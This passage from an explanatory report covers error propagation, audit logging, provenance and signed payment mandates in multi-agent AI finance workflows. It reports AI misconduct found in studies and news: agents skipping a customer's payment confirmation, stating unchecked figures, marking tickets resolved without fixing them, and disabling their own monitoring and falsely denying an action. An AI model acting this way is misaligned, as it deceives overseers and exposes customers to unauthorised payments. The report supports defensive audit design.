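The simplest failure occurs when an agent has information the next agent needs but does not pass it on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests language models on building AI applications for business tasks such as compliance review. An orchestrator collects the requirements and gives the programming to a coding agent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes in each request. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the orchestrator had the name of a required response field but never passed it on. In the compliance task, where most of these losses occurred, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.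 The benchmark distinguishes this failure from cases where the orchestrator never obtained the field or the coding agent received it and still made a mistake. In the yen example, accounts payable likewise had the currency but lost it.

Summaries can lose information gradually. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that worked out rules for themselves and passed them on in written notes. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when each agent summarised the original record. Deloitte's team had also asked a tool to shorten an existing summary. In the acquisition memo, the debt was already missing from the first summary, so the result suggests giving the valuation agent the contract findings themselves.

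A summary can also keep a fact but leave out what the next agent should do about it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* distinguishes between information that remains available and information that still guides what the next agent does. For instance, a memo might mention a $45 million guarantee without making clear that the buyer should subtract it from the price.

Summaries also sometimes add restrictions or authorisations that the record does not support. For *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave agents simulated tasks with a fixed list of permissions, then examined the summaries they wrote for their successors. In two models, 1.2 and 2.4 percent of summaries contained an unsupported restriction, while 0.1 and 1.3 percent contained an unsupported authorisation. The authorisations are rarer but more dangerous for payments. Part of the cause was how people had worded the instructions.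 When Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with a statement of where requirements come from, unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new tasks.

Default values, which contributed to both the yen payment and Citibank's error, cause trouble because they replace a visible gap with a plausible answer. Agents can also fill gaps with their own assumptions. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents working for a third. One assumes that the financial year ends in December, the other that it ends in March. The third agent, which combines their work, receives conflicting figures but cannot see the assumptions behind them.

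The agent that receives a handoff often treats the figures in it as verified. It usually can't tell a checked figure from an unchecked one, because both arrive in the same form. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) tested three agents that together matched invoices against a database. Weaker models sometimes stated a payment amount confidently without querying the database, and a reader could not tell from the statement alone whether a lookup had taken place. In a sample of 200 failures, about 68 percent involved an agent that skipped a required tool in this way. The strongest models tested completed every case, so the frequency depends heavily on the model.

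Status labels can also hide errors. Kacee Johnson of the AI Native Accounting Foundation told Accounting Today about support agents that marked customers' tickets "resolved" without solving the problem, so the company's figures looked fine until the customers came back. When Ma and colleagues simulated a contract-review task, the workflow bypassed the reviewer with access to the relevant policy in 149 of 240 runs. An agent that later receives a contract marked "reviewed" may have no way to tell that the wrong reviewer handled it. In a separate simulation, an agent relaying answers from specialists passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures of protected information it received.

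### Why good steps can make an unreliable chain

If each of the n steps in a chain succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, uses this formula to explain why small error rates matter more as chains grow.

| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
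| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |

A company that sends 1,000 invoices a month through ten steps, each 99 percent reliable, should expect errors in about 96 invoices.

Elina treats the formula as a rough guide because real steps are not independent. It gives the chance that no step goes wrong, but doesn't cover what happens after the first error. Later agents may notice a wrong figure, or they may build on it and make it more convincing. In the discount experiment by Ma and colleagues, later steps caught well over half of the errors. A company's losses depend on the share of errors caught this way as well as on p.

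It is also easy to underestimate how much a check weakens when the agent and the checker make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 payment out of 100 and a checker misses 1 error in 10. If their mistakes are independent, 1 payment in 1,000 goes out with an error. But if half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those, and the rate rises to 5.5 in 1,000. Citibank's six-eye review was an extreme case, because all three people shared the same misunderstanding.

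Measuring p is also difficult. A company could test each agent in the yen example on its own narrow task, record near-perfect scores, and still overpay the supplier. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a more realistic method. It measures how each agent responds to an input that contains an error, then combines those responses according to the workflow's structure to predict how strongly errors will spread.

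### Payments that succeeded without confirmation

Researchers from Singapore Management University and Mastercard found that a payment in a simulated checkout system could reach the right result even though an agent had skipped a control. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes the system's design. A conversational agent receives the customer's request and passes it to a supervisor, which passes it to a routing agent that starts the right procedure. A fourth agent reports the outcome back up the chain. The software stores card details separately and retrieves them when needed, so the language models do not have to reproduce them.

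In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) ran 18 models on 1,000 requests five times each, or 90,000 runs in total. A quarter of the requests were to make a payment. The usual measures record whether the task succeeded and whether the expected handoffs took place, regardless of their order. The researchers added a measure that compares the sequence of handoffs with the required one.

A correct payment required ten handoffs, including a return to the conversational agent so that the customer could confirm. When a customer wrote something direct, such as "Process my payment", some models treated the request as confirmation and made only eight of the ten handoffs. All eight were required, so precision was 100 percent and recall was 80 percent. The new measure combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1), which gives 88.9 percent for each such run.

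Ten of the 18 models skipped the confirmation at least once, and the other eight, including GPT-5.2, never did. All the hidden deviations followed the same pattern. Four of the ten models had perfect scores on both older measures. The effect was usually small. GPT-4.1 scored 99.96 percent on payments, which corresponds to about four or five skipped confirmations in 1,250 runs, and Qwen2.5:32b's score corresponds to about one. The largest gap, 5.45 percentage points, was for a small model that completed only about 53 percent of its payments.

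Even a rare shortcut matters for accountability, because an investigator may later need to find out whether the customer agreed to the payment. A company that monitors only completed payments would not discover the missing step until someone disputed a payment. The researchers also raised one model's success rate on payments from 3.2 to 94.7 percent by changing the software around it, using clearer instructions and fixed routing rules. These were simulated purchases by customers, so the rates do not carry over directly to payments to suppliers.

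### Checks placed between agents

Maat is a program that checks each handoff before the next agent receives it. It contains no language model and compares the data with a "contract", a list of facts and limits the workflow must respect. In one demonstration, a pricing agent passed on a properly formatted quote with a 40 percent discount when the contract allowed at most 10 percent. Maat blocked the quote before the invoicing agent could use it.

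Elina, who works for the company that developed Maat, tested it in 522 trials across six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. She introduced errors into the data and ran each workflow without checks, with warnings only, and with checks that could stop it. The checks caught some costly errors. In an insurance workflow, they stopped a payout of 1,310 euros when the correct amount was 810.

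The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. Elina then found that some of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success, even when nothing was wrong. She read all 94 stops, from 174 runs. Maat had caught the error she had introduced in 45 and another real error in 13. One was a justified referral, and 35 (37 percent) were false alarms.

| Workflow | Stops | False alarms | Change in score, excluding runs with unexplained stops | Change in score, counting unexplained stops as failures |
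|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales, from lead to invoice | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Business process review | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

An unexplained stop is one that the corrected scoring could not trace to a verified error. The more favourable column excludes these runs, so it shows how Maat performs when it stops for a good reason. The other column is closer to what a company would experience if nobody restarted the halted work. In that column, Maat made four of the six workflows worse. Elina withdrew the claim that Maat improved every workflow. She has since fixed the faults that caused the false alarms but has not yet published new live trials.

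The false alarms came from how people had built and configured the checks. In 22 cases, a setting carried over from earlier trials made Maat require more proof of where data came from, and it then failed to recognise the proof the agents had supplied. In four others, it compared a correct refusal to pay an insurance claim with the amount due on a valid one. A wrong rule fails the same way every time, which makes it easier to diagnose, but someone has to be responsible for testing it. Checks can also be configured too leniently. An agent in the retail workflow repeatedly counted the same revenue twice, much as TIBCO's bidders had counted shares twice. Maat recorded only a warning because nobody had set the rule against double counting to stop the chain.

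Such a check would work well for the yen invoice, since a rule could require the invoice to state a currency that matches the purchase order. The acquisition memo is harder to check, because a company may legitimately have no further debts to report. Eight of Maat's false alarms occurred because it treated an empty answer of this kind, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information. A rule could instead require the debts in the summary to match those in the contract-review agent's findings. That would reveal the missing 45 million dollars, but only because the agent had found the debt before leaving it out.

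## What must the log contain to reconstruct the chain?

When an error gets past the checks between agents, the company has to explain it from the audit log, the stored record of actions, inputs, approvals and handoffs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct what it did. They set out five conditions for such evidence.

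### Five conditions for an audit

The framework starts from the finding an auditor has to deliver. That finding covers an action, its circumstances, whether it complied with a rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each of these five parts depends on the log meeting a different condition, and a log can fail any one condition while meeting the other four.

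| Condition | What the framework measures | How the log of the yen payment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are recoverable | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary details that survive for each | It shows that the invoice agent saved a record, but not what was in it |
| The log covers the whole process | Share of phases it shows, such as retries and approvals, and the total length of the missing ones | It omits a first attempt at matching that failed |
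| Rules are checkable | Share of rules the log can settle, and the delay before a breach becomes detectable | No entry contains a currency |
| Responsibility is attributable | Share of actions traceable back to whoever started them, and the average length of the recovered chain | It names the payment agent, but not the process that called it |
| Evidence is intact | Level of protection against alteration, and the time needed to verify it | Staff can edit old entries unnoticed |

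The first condition needs two measures because a log can list every action but record too little about each one for an investigator to reconstruct the chain. For example, each entry might record only that an agent called a tool.

For the second condition, Nian and colleagues don't explain how to tell whether a log shows no retry because none happened or because nobody recorded it. Entries that mark the start and end of each phase might settle this. The framework also leaves each company to set the minimum score for each measure, with no evidence on where to set it.

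### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

A company might require a payment to be in the currency of the purchase order. A program can check this rule if the log contains both currencies. Nian and colleagues prove that if a field the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable, meaning the log can show neither compliance nor a breach. The table gives two possible logs of the yen payment.

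| Event | Log without a currency field | Log with a currency field |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing issues the order | 4,800,000 | 4,800,000, JPY |
| Supplier-data agent saves the supplier record | Saved | Saved, USD |
| Invoice agent saves the invoice | 4,800,000 | 4,800,000, currency empty |
| Invoice agent compares invoice and order | Matched | Matched, order in JPY, invoice currency empty |
| Payment agent prepares the payment | 4,800,000 | 4,800,000, USD |
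| Was the payment in the order's currency? | Undecidable | No |

Every figure in the first log agrees, so a reader could easily conclude that the payment was correct. The second log shows the breach and the step at which the currency disappeared. It records the currency field even though the invoice agent left it blank, so a reader can see that the agent didn't supply a currency.

Let F be the set of fields the rule requires, and let F₁ to Fₙ be the sets of fields the log preserves for each of the n relevant events. The log contains enough information to apply the rule only if F ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ, that is, if every required field appears for at least one event. If the rule requires a currency and no entry records one, adding more entries without a currency doesn't supply the missing field.

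The result applies only to the log. The company could still compare the purchase order with its bank statement and see that it had paid dollars for a yen order, but those documents would not show which agent had left out the currency.

When a record needed to check a rule is missing, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the rule was broken. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the invented example of an email that needed a person's approval, where a storage migration had destroyed the approval log for that hour. Someone may still have approved the email, so an auditor would be wrong to report a breach. The auditor should instead name the missing record and report its loss as a separate fault.

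### What a handoff record needs

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose one record format for every point at which information enters an agent, leaves it or changes form inside it. The following record adapts their format to a handoff between accounts payable and treasury, with some additions.

| Field | Content for the yen payment |
|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | One number for the purchase, which every department uses |
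| Sender and receiver | Invoice agent and payment agent, with the unit answerable for each |
| Input and output | The invoice and order as the invoice agent received them, and the record it saved |
| Model and configuration | Model version, instructions, and the rule that fills an empty currency with dollars |
| Authority | Who approved the payment, with the amount, currency and payee they approved |
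| Checks | Amount compared, currency not compared |
| Retries and refusals | Every failed or blocked attempt, with the reason |

The input is easy to leave out because the output looks like the result that matters. In the acquisition memo, the valuation agent's output shows only that it subtracted 120 million dollars of debt. The contract-review agent may never have found the other 45 million, it may have found the debt and left it out, or the valuation agent may have received the figure and ignored it. The inputs and outputs of both agents would show which happened. The auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) saves everything sent to the model before each call, so researchers don't have to guess what the agent saw.

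That system also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a requested name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

A logged approval is weak evidence unless the log also records what the person approved. Zhao and colleagues point out that a September 2026 draft standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. A payment log with only those fields could show that a manager approved a payment without showing the amount. Even a full approval record doesn't show what the approver understood. In the Citibank case, investigators learned that from emails.

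Shah and Kathrotia record whether a fixed rule or a language model made each check. If a model did, they also keep its prompt and answer so an auditor can examine the check itself.

A log can omit refused requests and still look complete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a widely used system for writing software. When its model asked for several tool calls at once, the surrounding program refused the request and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved records lacked calls the model had made, though everything they did contain was true. In a payment process, such a gap would matter if an agent had a payment blocked, changed the description and then succeeded. The final entry would look like an ordinary payment, and nobody could tell from the log whether the agent had corrected a mistake or evaded a control.

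### Linking records from separate platforms

Software engineers have a method for following one job through many programs. *A²E* (2026) describes its basic unit, the span, which is a record of one operation with its start, end and status. All the spans of a job share a trace identifier, and each records the identifier of its parent, the operation that led to it. In the yen payment, the bank transfer's parent would be the payment agent's step, whose parent would be the invoice agent's step, so an investigator could work backwards from the transfer.

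These links are easily lost when each agent keeps its own log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents in which staff had to join several logs to follow one request. Passing the trace identifier along with each request would have linked the logs directly. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) identifies W3C Trace Context as an existing common format for doing this across different services.

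*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each handoff twice, once when one agent sends it and once when the next receives it. The two records would also help settle disputes between departments. If accounts payable's record included a currency and treasury's did not, the fault would lie in the connection between the two departments' agents.

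This method is harder to apply in finance because agents often hand over work through a shared record instead of a message. The transaction identifier then has to be stored in the invoice record itself. Treasury may also combine 40 invoices into one payment run, and the log entry for that run then needs 40 parents instead of one.

The log needs a separate field for authority, because parent and child identifiers show which operation led to which, but not who had authority for it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* cites research showing that different divisions of authority can leave identical traces. The log must also link each number to the next, because links between operations are too coarse to trace the history of an individual figure.

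### How a hash chain exposes changes

Employees have a motive to alter a log after an expensive mistake. A common protection uses hashes, short codes that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on its own text and on the previous entry's code. In simplified form, the formula in *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes such a log for robots, is Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ entry i), where Lᵢ is the code for entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts.

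Suppose that after the loss, someone in accounts payable changes the currency in the first of three log entries to yen. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Code recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice agent saves 4,800,000, currency empty | 7c1e | e55a |
| 2 | Invoice agent reports "matched" | b093 | 41d7 |
| 3 | Payment agent prepares 4,800,000 USD | 2fd8 | 96b0 |

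If the editor changes only the text of entry 1, the text no longer matches its stored code, 7c1e. If the editor replaces that code with e55a, entry 2's code no longer matches, because the program computed it from 7c1e. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every later code, which takes a computer almost no time. The new chain is then consistent, and only someone who kept the old final code, 2fd8, can tell that the chain was replaced.

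*AuthGuard-R* therefore signs the latest code at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval, the more recent history someone could replace without immediate detection. For high-risk uses, the paper suggests a deposit after every privileged action. Releasing a large payment would be a comparable action.

Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What someone could still do |
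|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change any entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | Alter the text of an entry, since no code protects it |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Replace the whole chain, if nobody outside holds an earlier code |
| 3 | Signed, so that outsiders can verify the entries | Sign a false entry, or never record an event |

A signature can reveal only changes made to a log after signing. If staff could edit the log freely for six months before the company signed it, the signature would not reveal any edits they made during that time.

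### What a valid log cannot prove

Even at the highest level, the protection covers entries only once they exist. It cannot show that an entry was true or that the log includes every event. Dai and colleagues tested this by making the software around an agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

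Zhao and colleagues prove the point about completeness by comparing two possible histories, which can be illustrated with payments. In the first, an agent makes two payments, both with approval. In the second, it makes the same two payments and a third without approval, which it doesn't log. The agent's log, including its signatures, is identical in both cases, so nobody can establish from that log alone that every payment had approval. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one payment that certainly happened and a complete record of approvals that contains none for it.

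Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered records either. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, a panel of people identified 37 percent of the altered copies. Two language models identified 49 percent each. A third identified 85 percent but also misclassified 42 percent of the unaltered records as altered.

The researchers detected alterations by using a second record from a separate program, which logged everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, along with every process started and file changed. They compared the two records, looking for events missing from either. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the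 software that wrote it.

Companies have an advantage over most users of agents because the bank independently records every payment. Comparing the agents' log with the bank statement in both directions would expose payments that no agent logged and logged payments that were never made. The bank doesn't record the handoffs before a payment, so those need a second record inside the company. The acquisition memo needs one too, because it doesn't pass through any outside institution until someone makes an offer.

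### Why an agent's own account is not evidence

Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so asking the agent about a loss is the quickest way to get an explanation but may produce a false one. Their design therefore has ordinary program code write every record to a store that the agent cannot modify. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one agent had falsely denied something it had done.

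An agent can also give a wrong account without appearing to hide anything. After its restart, Lobstar Wilde concluded that it had just bought all of its tokens, and it would probably have repeated that mistake if asked to explain the transfer.

What an agent wrote at the time is still useful as evidence of what it reported. The word "matched" in the log proves that the invoice agent reported a match and that the payment agent received that report, but not that the invoice matched the order. A company can easily lose this distinction when it uses a language model to investigate. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label which of their citations rested on something other than the agent's own words, and all three overestimated that share, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

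### Are such logs practical?

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of measurements, all from tools they developed themselves. The first tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is negligible.

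False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks chosen for the test but also flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a month would have about 120 false alarms to review. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, which an investigator needs when work crosses departments.

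The second measurement is a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. The researchers argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect because the scan did not examine any logs. The raw count may also be too high. When the researchers scanned another project with a later version of the scanner, it automatically classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because of that project's deliberate design. The survey of 16 frameworks by Dai and colleagues is more direct evidence that adequate records are rare.

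The third measurement is of how much an investigator can recover without logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that gives each agent a secret key, which slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can use this hidden signal to work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. The researchers also tried to identify the agent at fault from records of failed tasks. With the agents' names removed, they succeeded in 22 to 24 percent of cases using the hidden signal and in at most 4 percent without it. With the names intact, they succeeded in 33 to 54 percent.

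This method would help little in either invented case. A payment order probably contains too few words to carry the signal. The acquisition memo is longer, but later agents rewrite what earlier ones produced, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. A trace in the finished memo also can't reveal a debt that the memo leaves out.

### Cost, confidentiality and retention

The records are small, averaging 524 bytes each in tests by Shah and Kathrotia. At that size, a job with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such jobs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The full inputs and outputs take up more space, particularly screenshots, which can reach gigabytes per thousand transfers. Shah and Kathrotia keep this material in a separate store and put only its location and hash in the log.

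Separate storage also helps with confidentiality. A complete log of the acquisition would contain the target's contracts and the buyer's highest price, and many of the staff who maintain logs should not see either. The company can let them verify the hashes while restricting the full text to investigators. An ordinary hash protects short items such as bank account numbers poorly, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore hash fixed identifiers with a secret key.

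How long to keep the full text is harder to decide. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation favour collecting and keeping as little personal data as possible, but an investigator may not know for years which details matter. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

A company could keep different fields for different periods, subject to legal retention requirements. Identifiers, versions, check results and hashes are small and mostly not personal, so it can keep them for a long time. Knight Capital's 2012 loss traced back to a change made in 2005, which is a reason to keep the configuration history longest. The company could delete the full text sooner. If it deletes the contract summary and the valuation agent's input, it can still use the remaining hash to check whether a copy produced later is genuine. But if no copy turns up, nobody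 can show whether the summary mentioned the 45 million dollars.

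## How can a figure or a payment order be traced to its source?

A provenance record links each output to the specific inputs behind it. An investigator can start from the 780 million dollars in the acquisition memo and follow the links back to the contracts, without reading everything else the agents did that week. An audit log, which lists events, can show that the valuation agent ran after the contract-review agent had finished, but it may not show which debt figure went into the price.

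A payment order needs two such traces. Its amount comes from an invoice, but its authority comes from a person.

### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for these records. The model, *PROV-DM* (2013), describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything whose history someone wants to record, such as a contract, a summary or a single figure. An activity, such as a contract review, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term includes the manager who approves a memo as well as AI agents.

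Named relations connect them.

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the acquisition memo |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity began to draw on an entity | The valuation used the contract summary |
| Was generated by | An activity produced a new entity | The price was generated by the valuation |
| Was derived from | One entity affected the making of another | The price was derived from the debt figure |
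| Acted on behalf of | One agent worked under another's authority | The valuation agent acted on behalf of the finance team |

Under the last relation, the party that delegates the work "retains some responsibility for the outcome". The model records that this responsibility exists but doesn't measure it.

Derivation is a stronger claim than use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. PROV does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place, which becomes a problem when the activity is a language model reading a long prompt.

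### Extending PROV to AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds AI agents to the provenance model. It treats each tool use and language model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. Once a programmer marks a tool with one line of code, the system records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the language model saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. The first version recorded only the AI agent's name and identifier, though the format can also hold software versions.

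The test case comes from metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where a machine prints a part in up to thousands of layers. For each layer, a physics simulation scores the possible settings, and an AI agent chooses among them, taking its earlier decisions into account. One bad choice can therefore affect the layers above it, much as a wrong figure passes from one financial agent to the next.

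After finding a faulty decision, an engineer can query the graph in both directions. The backward query leads through the prompt and the scores to the original sensor data. The forward query lists every later decision that the faulty one influenced. In finance, the forward query would find the other memos and forecasts that relied on the same wrong debt figure and so also need correcting.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on an imitation of the printing workflow, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The demonstration shows that the graph can hold the necessary links, but not how often an investigator who follows them finds the right cause.

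### Tracing the 780 million dollars

Suppose the target company in the memo example has three loan agreements: A for $80 million, B for $40 million and C for $45 million. The contract-review agent reads all three and records a finding for each, then writes a summary that includes only A and B. The graph looks like this.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| Price, 780 million | Valuation | Business value and total debt |
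| Business value, 900 million | Financial modelling | Projections of revenue, costs and cash |
| Total debt, 120 million | Summary of findings | Findings 1 and 2 |
| Finding 1, 80 million | Contract review | Agreement A |
| Finding 2, 40 million | Contract review | Agreement B |
| Finding 3, 45 million | Contract review | Agreement C |

An investigator who starts from the price can trace it to the business value and the total debt, then trace the total debt to findings 1 and 2, and those to agreements A and B. Each link is correct and the arithmetic works: 900 − (80 + 40) = 780. The trace never reaches agreement C because nothing in the price came from it, so someone who verified every step would conclude that the price was right.

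A company can detect the missing debt only by tracing forward from the findings. Finding 3 has a source but nothing derives from it, so a query for findings with no onward link would list it. The company can run that query before the memo goes out, even if no one suspects an error.

The query's result depends on how finely the graph divides the work. If the graph treats the summary as one entity and the contracts as another, it will show only that the agent used the contracts to write the summary. Those contracts include agreement C, so a reader may assume that the summary covers it, even though the agent wrongly left it out.

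PROV-AGENT's automatic recording can show that all three findings were in the prompt and what the model wrote in response, but not which parts of the prompt affected the response. To trace individual figures, a company could require the contract-review agent to label every amount it passes on with the identifier of the source finding, and use ordinary code for the addition and subtraction. Someone would still have to check the identifiers, because the agent supplies them itself.

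### How to detect an omission

The right check depends on where the 45 million dollars dropped out.

| What happened | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent recorded the debt but left it out of the summary | A reconciliation of the findings with the summary |
| The agent read agreement C but recorded no debt | A required entry for every contract, with a lawyer rereading a sample |
| Agreement C never reached the agent | A comparison with an outside list, such as the loans in the target's accounts |
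| The agent judged the debt irrelevant and dropped it | A statement of what it left out and why |

A reconciliation compares the items received with the items carried forward. Every finding must appear either in the summary or, with a reason, on a list of exclusions. In the memo, the findings add up to 165 million dollars, the summary to 120 million and the exclusions to zero, so 45 million is unexplained. The check should compare identifiers as well as totals, because two mistakes can cancel each other out. If the summary omitted agreement C and counted another 45 million dollar loan twice, the total would still be correct.

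Ordinary code can do this comparison with little computing power, but it can only find what the agent recorded. A required list can also reveal omissions, because the agent has to fill in a row for every contract with either an amount or the words "no debt found". A blank row means the agent skipped the contract, while "no debt found" is a claim a lawyer can check. The checking program has to tell the two apart, which Maat sometimes failed to do.

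Neither check helps if agreement C was never in the files. To detect that gap, the company needs a list that the agent did not produce. The target's accounts are the obvious choice, although they may omit some obligations, such as a recent guarantee.

A statement of exclusions is weak on its own, because an agent that overlooked a debt will probably overlook it again when listing what it left out. The statement is more useful when the agent had a legitimate reason to exclude a debt. For example, the seller may have agreed to repay a loan before the sale, in which case the buyer should not subtract it. If the agent has to write that reason down, a person can disagree with it.

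### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

An agent can also cite a source beside each figure in the memo, so the reader doesn't have to query the graph. Some cited sources don't exist, such as academic works cited in Deloitte's report for the Australian government. A program can catch this by looking up every cited document in the deal files.

A cited document may be real but not support the statement. If a payment record said "4,800,000 dollars" and cited the Japanese supplier's invoice, the invoice would contain that number, but in a different currency. A program that searched the invoice for "4,800,000" would accept the citation.

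The memo gives total debt as 120 million, citing loan agreement A for 80 million and loan agreement B for 40 million. Both citations are sound, but neither agreement can show that there are no other debts. The proper source for a total is the completed list of all the contracts.

The rate of citation failures depends on the model and the documents, so a company should measure it on its own contracts by having lawyers check a random sample. It shouldn't rely on the model's own assessment, which was too favourable in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. If the agent must copy word for word the sentence that contains the figure, ordinary code can confirm that the sentence is in the contract, and the lawyer can start with that sentence instead of the whole agreement. The lawyer may still need to look up terms defined elsewhere in the contract.

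### How a signed mandate binds a payment

PROV can record that a payment agent acted on a treasurer's behalf, but the company's software writes that record and may be wrong about what the treasurer approved. The treasurer's digital signature is better evidence because only the holder of the secret key can produce it, anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and it is valid only for the exact text that was signed.

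The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signatures to purchases by AI agents. Google developed it and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is based on mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and pay. An "open" mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet arranged, and a "closed" mandate covers one specific purchase. If the company in the yen example had used AP2 to buy its equipment while the manager was absent, the steps would have been as follows.

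1. The agent drafts the limits: this supplier, this equipment, and at most 4,800,000 in the currency JPY.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows the limits to the manager. The manager signs them, creating one open mandate for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The supplier prepares an offer with the goods, price and currency, and signs it.
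4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that offer. Both contain a hash of the supplier's offer, which ties them to this purchase and no other.
5. The credential provider, which controls access to the payment account, compares the closed payment mandate with the manager's limits. It issues a payment credential only if the payment fits them.
6. The supplier compares the goods with the manager's limits, and its payment processor verifies that the credential belongs to this offer.
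7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the mandate it answers.

A manager who is present signs the closed mandates directly, so open mandates are unnecessary. Ordinary code must perform all the checks, even for a participant that otherwise uses a language model.

The yen payment would have failed at step 5 because of the mismatch between dollars and yen. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires every payment mandate to state a currency, which cannot be filled in by default and must match the currency of the signed limit.

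The currency code also determines what amount a number represents. AP2 writes payment amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so 27999 with the code USD means $279.99. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so 4800000 with the code JPY means 4,800,000 yen, but with the code USD it would mean 48,000 dollars. AP2's documentation is inconsistent, because it defines the maximum in a spending limit as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A company that adopts such a format should test how each of its systems reads the same number.

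A mandate protects only what it specifies. Someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice within it, as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out. The agent also drafts the limits, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the person wants. If the draft wrongly gave the amount in dollars and the manager signed it without noticing, every later check would treat dollars as correct. Citibank's three reviewers similarly approved a payment without noticing the error.

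AP2 also suits shopping better than accounts payable. It began with card payments, with bank transfers planned for later. The specification doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another, so a company whose payment passes through three departments' agents would have to design that part itself.

### Signing a sequence of steps

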